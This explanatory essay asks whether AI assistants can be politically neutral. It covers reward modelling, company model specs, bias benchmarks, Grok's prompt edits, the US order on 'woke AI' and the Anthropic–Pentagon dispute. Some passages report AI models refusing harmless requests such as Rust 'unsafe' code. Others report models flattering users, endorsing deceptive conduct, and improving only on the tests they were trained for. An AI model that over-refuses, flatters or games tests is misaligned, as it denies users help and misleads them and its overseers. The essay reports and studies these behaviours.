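A language model gets its first habits from its training text. If most of the advice to daughters in that text comes from American magazines and websites, the model will probably give similar advice. Much of the web is spam, so developers also use automatic filters to pick out better writing for training. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, an early language model, and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It tended to give higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it, because the filter was built to favour text that resembled books, Wikipedia and popular web pages, and some teenagers write more like that than others.

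In post-training, the builder adds written rules. OpenAI calls its rulebook the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, calls its own *Claude's Constitution* (2026). *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of getting such rules into a model. In one, the model uses the rules to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and then a model, not a person, judges which of two answers follows them better. Another method breaks the rules into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contains profanity, and turns the results into a score. People still have to write the rules, and one project that asked 1,002 members of the public to help found that different groups wanted conflicting things.

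People rate answers too. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. They presumably disagreed at times over which answer was clearer or more accurate, but on a question like the one about the shop, two careful raters can disagree because they were brought up differently.

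### How ratings become a reward

To train on these comparisons, builders turn them into numbers. They usually train a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score, r, so that the gap between two scores matches how often raters prefer one answer to the other. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

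If the two scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1.

If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, then 1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)) = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, so exp(r(B) − r(A)) ≈ 0.67. A's lead, r(A) − r(B), is therefore ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

The builder then trains the assistant to give answers with high scores, but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from how the model answered before this stage. Without the penalty, the model may find strange answers that score well and are no use to anybody. The size of the penalty depends on a weight, usually written β. If the training works perfectly, the result for two answers is:

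odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With a lead of ln 1.5, the multiplier is 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the assistant ends up giving answer A, first if it started with no preference and then if its training text had made it lean towards B.

| Penalty weight β | Model started with A 50% of the time | Model started with A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
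| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

With a weight of 1, a model that started out equally likely to give A or B gives A as often as raters preferred it. With a weight of 0.1, it almost never gives B, even though 40% of raters preferred it. At that weight, even a 51% majority would grow to about 60%. An engineer may choose the weight to keep the model's writing sensible or to get good test results, without considering the question raters disagreed about, yet the weight determines how far the majority's view displaces the minority's.

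The formula also gives the same lead, 0.41, in two different situations where raters choose A 60% of the time. Every rater might be slightly torn and lean towards A, or 60% of them might always choose A and 40% always choose B because they come from families with different ideas of duty. The formula treats both as one person's hesitation, which is reasonable in the first case but handles the minority badly in the second.

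Real training is messier, so the percentages are only illustrative. A 60–40 split wouldn't be quite neutral either, because each user would get A or B by chance. A builder might do better to reward a third answer that takes both the daughter's and the father's wishes seriously. Raters would then have to judge how much space to give each, and the same arithmetic would apply where they disagreed.

### Instructions and refusals

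After training, the builder can still change the assistant through the system prompt, as xAI did when it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Businesses that deploy the assistant, which Anthropic calls operators, can do this too. In Anthropic's example, an airline instructs Claude not to discuss the weather. The airline probably doesn't want its chatbot to seem to be predicting delays, though a customer who can't see the instruction might think Claude was hiding something useful. Anthropic tells Claude to follow such instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, and to be more careful the more harm they could do.

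A recruitment agency might therefore deploy an assistant that promotes jobs in other cities, and the woman with the shop might never learn why she got answer A. The agency would then bear some of the responsibility. Under Anthropic's terms, operators who accept its policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. But Anthropic also describes itself as "ultimately responsible for Claude", and companies don't usually say that about a neutral tool.

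The builder also has to decide when the assistant should refuse. Some refusals are plainly about safety, but others depend on contestable ideas of what is good for people. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who had just finished medical school and asked for a letter in the voice of their late father, using his nickname for them and his favourite sayings. Three Claude models declined, one because it might "blur important boundaries" during grief. Most of the other models agreed. When another user wanted a short piece of code for an assignment due the next day, three Claude models instead offered a lesson, which a teacher might approve of but the user hadn't asked for.

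Some refusals are mistakes. Several models refused to write code using a feature that the programming language Rust labels "unsafe", though programmers use it every day. These were the larger models, possibly because they had received more safety training. The smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.

### Why there is always a default

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine a woman who runs school cafeterias and finds that children take more of whatever she puts at the front. She can put the fruit first, or the cakes, or arrange the food at random, but something has to come first. Thaler and Sunstein call this kind of arranging "choice architecture", and argue that people who do it can't avoid influencing others.

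The builder of an AI assistant also has to choose defaults. Any answer has to start somewhere, and has to be long or short, warm or brisk. Even when a user asks for "a word that means happy", an example from Anthropic, the assistant has to guess whether the user wants one word or several.

One way around this is to make people choose. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested this for organ donation in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). In their online experiment, 42% of people became donors when they had to opt in, 82% stayed donors when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% agreed to donate when they had to choose with no default. So a default isn't inevitable for a single important question, and an assistant could ask the woman what matters to her before giving advice. But a request for a simple email leaves dozens of things open, and few people would use an assistant that asked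 about them all, so somebody has to decide which ones are worth asking about.

Builders have to choose some defaults, but that doesn't justify every choice. A cafeteria manager has to put some food first, yet this doesn't excuse putting the cakes there because the baker paid her. Defaults also differ in how much control they leave users. Some are easy to notice and change, while others stay in place whatever the user says.

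OpenAI's rules differ in how easily they can be overridden. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that users can override a "user-level" principle by saying so, while a hint from the context is enough to override a "guideline". Nobody can override the top rules, which OpenAI calls root-level. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version, from February 2025, where the instruction to take an objective point of view was user-level and the rule that no topic is off limits was a guideline. A warning also restricts users less than a refusal, because they can read past it.

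A default that is easy to change can still have a large effect, because most people leave it alone. In the organ donation experiment, opting out was easy, yet making donation the default nearly doubled the number of donors. The woman with the shop can ask for her father's side, but only if she notices that the answer gave it less space.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an assistant only obeys.

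OpenAI's position on taking sides has changed since the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the assistant was supposed to say that it wasn't, without arguing further. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the current version allows the assistant to take a side when a user asks it to, but it should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

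Anthropic is more reserved about opinions. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. By default, Claude is not supposed to volunteer its views on divisive political issues. Both companies thus aim at neutrality on some questions while openly giving their models values on others. These aims are consistent, as they were for the school that invited both candidates to speak.

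OpenAI and Anthropic take similar approaches to warning users. OpenAI wants its model to point out what a user may have overlooked, for example that they might regret sending an angry email. But in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Anthropic says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then fix it the user's way. It calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also argues against a rule of always recommending professional help when someone brings up their feelings, because Claude might learn from it to care more about ticking boxes than about helping.

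OpenAI and Anthropic both let people change much of how their models behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Anthropic has the same three layers. Operators can adjust or restrict Claude's defaults and decide how much users may change, but they cannot override some protections for users.

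OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they want their models to think. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's constitution as mainly about character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision widened the gap. OpenAI dropped its instructions to love humanity and be curious, calling them style guidance, and he objects that loving humanity is not a style. Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as what they want now. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, for instance, Claude should give it but also show that it cares whether they have other people to turn to. Most of us would want that from a friend, but it is also a view about how people should live, which someone who prefers solitude might not share.

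### What values assistants express in practice

These documents set out what the companies want, while *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined the values in Claude's actual answers. The researchers took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model read the conversations and label the values in them. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide an answer. Human reviewers who checked the method found that 98.8% of the labels were accurate.

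The list contained 3,307 values, including "architectural clarity" and "filial piety". The most common were "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" (22.9%), "transparency" (17.4%), "clarity" (16.6%) and "thoroughness" (14.3%). Someone who believes an assistant can be neutral might find this reassuring, because few people object to values such as clarity.

The values that appeared mainly in particular kinds of conversation are harder to call neutral. When people asked for advice about relationships, Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". A therapist in Boston would probably agree with that advice, but if the woman with the shop comes from a family where children don't set boundaries with their parents, it supports her against her father, or perhaps supports neither of them.

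Claude supported the values that users expressed in about 43% of the conversations. In 6.6%, it reframed them by acknowledging the user's concern but suggesting another way of looking at it, and in 5.4% it resisted them. In most of the rest, users expressed no values for it to respond to. Strong resistance was most common when users valued "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", often while trying to get Claude to produce something harmful.

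The study has two weaknesses as evidence about defaults. A Claude model did the labelling, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may label too many responses as showing helpfulness. The values Claude expressed also depended partly on the user's. When it supported a user who had expressed a value, it repeated that value about a fifth of the time, so the figures mix default behaviour with responses to particular people.

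Zhang and colleagues tested the defaults more directly by giving different assistants the same requests. They drew random pairs of values from the list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that would force a choice between the two. In one, a manager about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests.

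Each answer got a score from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, if half the models scored 1 and half scored 5, the standard deviation would be about 2. More than 70,000 of the requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The differences partly followed company lines. Claude models more often showed "ethical responsibility", OpenAI's models "efficiency and resource optimization", and Gemini and Grok "emotional depth". All twelve assistants received the same requests, so these differences come from the assistants and not from the user's words. The requests were artificial and deliberately hard, so the study doesn't measure how often such differences arise in ordinary use.

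Other studies compare assistants with people. For *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models questions from international surveys, on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust, and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers asked the more recent models to answer like someone from a particular country, the match improved for 71% to 81% of the countries. Most users can therefore weaken this default fairly easily if they think to mention where they live, but this doesn't work for everyone.

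Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues gave several models 1,360 everyday dilemmas and found steady preferences, such as for care over loyalty, which could matter a good deal to the father. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most of the models also tended to say "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such an assistant might tell the woman not to leave if she asked whether to leave, and not to stay if she asked whether to stay. Cheung and colleagues traced both habits to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, though it is hard to imagine that any company wanted its model to favor "no".

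### How far the builder controls the result

An AI model may not end up with the values its developer writes down for it. Constantin reports that OpenAI has admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

The rules a company writes for its model can conflict. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the 2025 version of the Model Spec. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which fits the Spec's rule about factual accuracy but not its rule about presenting views from anywhere on the spectrum. When a business asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both seemed to break the rule about objectivity, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that "a truly neutral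 position may not exist" in such cases. The three models they used as judges often gave different verdicts on whether an answer followed the Spec, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Training also doesn't always carry over from one situation to another. For *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in different ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on this test to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution, or on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's behaviour only on the test, not on separate audits.

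Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging account in a December 2026 update on the priorities of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the effects of some kinds of training spread well beyond the examples, but a builder can't assume that the effects of its own training will.

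An assistant's values can differ from its builder's. Musk campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024, yet when an undecided voter in Zhang and colleagues' study demanded to know whom to vote for, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. This is good evidence that not every slant is deliberate, but it is much weaker as an excuse. A developer that doesn't know how its assistant will behave outside training has a reason to restrict its use, and would have little excuse if it released the assistant without restrictions and someone was harmed.

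### Whether defaults change what users think

An assistant's slant matters more if users adopt it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and had been set up to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good for society as people who wrote alone, and the effect was about as large in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, the answers of people who had used an assistant also moved towards the side it favoured, and many didn't notice its slant.

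That experiment's assistant used GPT-3, now a very old model, but the result has held up. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, ran two further experiments with a total of 2,582 people, on subjects including standardised testing and the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people were again unaware of the bias. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. This is evidence against the idea that a builder can keep a slanted default as long as it labels the slant. The researchers also found that the information in the suggestions didn't fully explain the change, so people weren't simply learning good new arguments.

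Conversations can have a similar effect. Jillian Fisher, who also led the paper arguing that political neutrality in AI is impossible, worked with other colleagues on *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). Their experiment involved 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. In one task, participants gave their opinions on political topics that few of them knew much about, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. In both tasks, they answered before and after discussing the subject with a chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to respond as a radical Democrat, a radical Republican or a neutral citizen.

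People who talked to a slanted chatbot tended to move towards its position, even when it was on the other side politically. Those who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less. The study is a good demonstration of what a hidden instruction can do, but the slants were much stronger than an ordinary default, many of the topics were obscure, and the researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation. Voters who already know the candidates moved much less in the search engine experiments, and the same is probably true here. (Whether the assistants people actually use lean to one side is something that companies and governments now try to measure.)

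A default can also affect users without favouring any party. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make up. An assistant like this takes the side of whoever is typing, so if the woman with the shop had quarrelled with her father, it would probably support whichever of them wrote to it first. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again, so a company that trains its assistant on users' ratings will tend to get more flattery unless it acts to prevent it.

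## Neutrality as a test score and as a condition of government purchase

An assistant that flatters its users by agreeing with socialists and conservatives alike would score well on some tests of political slant and poorly on others. These tests have mattered more since July 2025, when President Trump ordered US government agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

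### Questionnaires

Researchers began by giving models political quizzes written for people. They often used the Political Compass Test, which asks whether the respondent agrees or disagrees with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". The test scores the answers on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models' positions on the Political Compass quiz were unreliable. The quiz has no neutral option, so most earlier studies had ordered models to choose an answer. Without that order, four of the ten models tested in the 2024 study never chose one. When models didn't choose, they usually said that an AI has no opinions, and often argued for both sides. When the researchers forced a choice, small changes in wording moved GPT-3.5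 by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's chart. It also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements.

But the two models in the rewording test stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout, so the quiz gave some evidence of which way they leaned, though not of how far. A score near the centre is harder to interpret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests that the smallest models may land there because they barely respond to the content of the statements. A single left–right score can also hide differences on particular kinds of question. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed commercial models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download, and concluded that testers need several scales.

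### Ratings by users and requests for ordinary writing

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers, according to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, followed by those of xAI, which advertises unbiased answers, and rated Google's the least slanted. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and trusted them more.

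Democrats noticed the slant too, not only people on the right. But the study measures how answers look to readers, and Hall accepts that what users find neutral may not be true. Readers could still fairly call some answers one-sided, such as one model's argument for abolishing the death penalty, which didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

Most people ask an assistant to write things rather than asking about its politics. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combines 3,916 request templates from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 issues, each worded in neutral, favourable and unfavourable terms. This gives about 2.49 million requests. The researchers tried about a quarter of them on eight models from late 2024.

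When prompts were worded neutrally, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 69 of them and for or against on the other 111. Few people would object to its stance against domestic violence, but it also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. It would usually argue the other side if asked, though it often added an unrequested caveat.

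For 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the models with volunteers who had voted on a political website. On 17 of them, all the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. On the death penalty, though, Democrats were about evenly divided while the models were firmly against it, so "leans Democratic" is only a rough description. The study doesn't show where the slant came from. Training a model to be fair and kind might lead it to support same-sex marriage, even if the company never thought about either party. The 20 issues also may not represent American politics as a whole.

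### Companies that test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI asked about each topic in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Another of its models, GPT-5 thinking, then graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The grader looked for five faults:

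- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's view;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side when the user hadn't asked for that;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI's older models did worst, with scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Its GPT-5 models did better, scoring about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

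OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any political bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand were political, for example, nearly a tenth of the political answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be under 0.01%.

Anthropic published its own test a month later, while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests, each asking for help with the same topic from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally deep, engaged and well supported. A model would get a low score if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok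 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Claude graded its own answers, which is a reason for suspicion, although two competitors scored slightly higher. When GPT-5 graded pairs as a check, it agreed with Claude on 92% of them, while human judges agreed with one another on only 85%. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was helpful in tone but didn't do what the user had asked. A bigger problem than self-grading is that Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt.

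Each company measured neutrality by its own definition. An assistant that flatters its users could do well on Anthropic's main score, because it would help both sides with equal enthusiasm, but it would lose points with OpenAI's grader for amplifying their views. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. It also released its questions and grading instructions so that outsiders could try them.

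### What outside tests found in 2026

In May 2026, Phan, Kim and colleagues gave newer models a stricter test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, chose 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. They asked each model to argue for and against each subject. One score measured whether the model's rhetoric was similar for the two subjects in a pair, and the other measured whether its answers were helpful.

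| Model | Consistent rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

A model needs both scores to be high. One that hedges everything will be consistent in its rhetoric but useless, and one that writes whatever propaganda the user wants will be helpful but slanted each time. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write one on Islam, offering to criticise particular doctrines and movements instead. Each answer might seem reasonable alone, and a user who saw only one could not notice the difference.

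The low scores partly reflect the choice of pairs. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so an accurate writer wouldn't criticise them in matching terms. GPT-5.5 was also both the judge and one of the models tested, though the researchers report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 1,000 requests, rewarding it for balance and helpfulness together. Its rhetoric score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, better than any of the large models. It also improved on Anthropic's paired requests, from 82% to 98%. These results are evidence against a builder's claim that it can't do anything about slant. Instructions alone did less than training. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the rhetoric became more consistent, but the answers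 became less helpful by about the same amount.

All of these tests concern American politics, but *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent situations involving different countries. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of the pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models.

### The order against "woke AI"

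President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two conditions for any language model the government buys. The model must be truthful and admit uncertainty, and it must be ideologically neutral.

The government argues that it should hesitate to regulate what companies sell to the public, but that as a customer it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The order cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures, and another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it made them for other races. An agency that needs accurate information about history has good reason to object to the first, and most people would call the second a double standard.

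The main objection is that the order takes a side. It forbids models to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the concepts it objects to, but it names no right-wing dogma. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) observed that the order's idea of bias leans towards the government's own positions. A president from the other party could keep the sentence about neutrality and replace the examples. Brookings points out that President Biden's order on AI addressed the opposite danger, that AI would reproduce discrimination.

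The rule is milder than the title suggests. It forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments. This is neutrality of aim, so an unintended slant may comply. The rule also allows such judgments if the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. Read literally, it means a company could sell an openly conservative or socialist model. Hall complained in *AI's Political Architecture* that the government had not explained how to measure ideological bias or how to avoid sliding into censorship.

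### What sellers must disclose

The White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to ask every seller for four things:

- its policy on acceptable use;
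- a document describing the model, its training or its data;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, the content filters, the results of political bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the seller then pays to remove the model. The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

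Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the guidance in effect lets sellers assess themselves, since it accepts their test results and sends them users' complaints. Agencies also have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the big AI companies already had contracts. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in telling OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but the government kept using it.

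### Grok's instructions

Musk has said that Grok should be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". In February 2025 users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without permission, and started publishing its prompts. The July instruction about politically incorrect claims and the "MechaHitler" posts followed. Later that month, after users noticed Grok looking up Musk's opinions before answering, xAI told it not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

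The *New York Times* compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions under different versions of these instructions. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The newspaper reported in September 2025 that by 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A quiz has the weaknesses described above, but the newspaper also found changes that closely followed Musk's complaints. On 10 July Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates, a long-standing worry of his.

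The ratings by Republicans and Democrats suggest that xAI's models leaned left before these edits, so Musk could reply that he was correcting a slant. That might justify making Grok survey several views, but not replacing one contestable answer with the owner's. Because xAI has published the prompt, an edit like this might even count as a judgment that users can readily find, which the executive order permits.

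A model's score can also drop sharply between versions. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's paired requests in 2025, but Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues used the same requests. The two groups may have used different settings, and neither group examined the edits to the prompt, but a buyer who relied on the first score would want to know about the second.

### A buyer that wanted no limits

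The executive order calls for a model that takes no side. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted a different kind of neutrality, a model it could use for anything legal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a risk to the military's supply chain.

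The usual positions are reversed here. Anthropic was trying to keep some control over how its product was used, and the customer told it not to.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations, just as a company that makes lorries doesn't get to tell the army where to drive them. Officials also said they had no intention of doing either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Elected politicians can make laws on surveillance and weapons, and voters can remove them, but nobody elected Anthropic. The government also told the courts that a company with such objections might alter its model or switch it off during an operation. Anthropic answered that it couldn't do this once Claude was running on the military's own systems.

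Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He also argued that the law has not caught up with AI, because the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and a model could assemble these into a picture of almost anyone's life. If he is right, requiring that a model's uses be lawful protects people less than it appears to.

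Both sides have a point, and ordinary contract law could have dealt with most of the dispute, since Anthropic was free to refuse the terms and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. The harder question is whether the government may punish a company for refusing. Besides losing sales, Anthropic will find it harder to say that the uses it still permits are the customer's business alone, because forbidding two uses shows that it can forbid others.

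Companies selling AI to civilian agencies nearly faced a similar demand. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that in March the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that would override sellers' own terms and include a licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm's later *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says that the June version pulled back from this and capped what a seller could owe for removing its system. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

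### Where the case stands

The Pentagon had acted under two different statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts, which disagreed. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government's measures were "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling allows the Pentagon to drop Claude, but bars the government from ordering every agency to cut ties with Anthropic or stopping military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

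The government replied that the designation before the other court was a separate action under a separate law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The wording of the laws may partly explain the different results, since the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the law in the Washington case covers sabotage by "any person".

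At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, had called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao's worry is serious, but Claude would have been just as much a black box if Anthropic had accepted Hegseth's terms. Her worry is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a neutral tool, because a buyer can't count on a machine to do only what it is told if nobody fully understands how it works.

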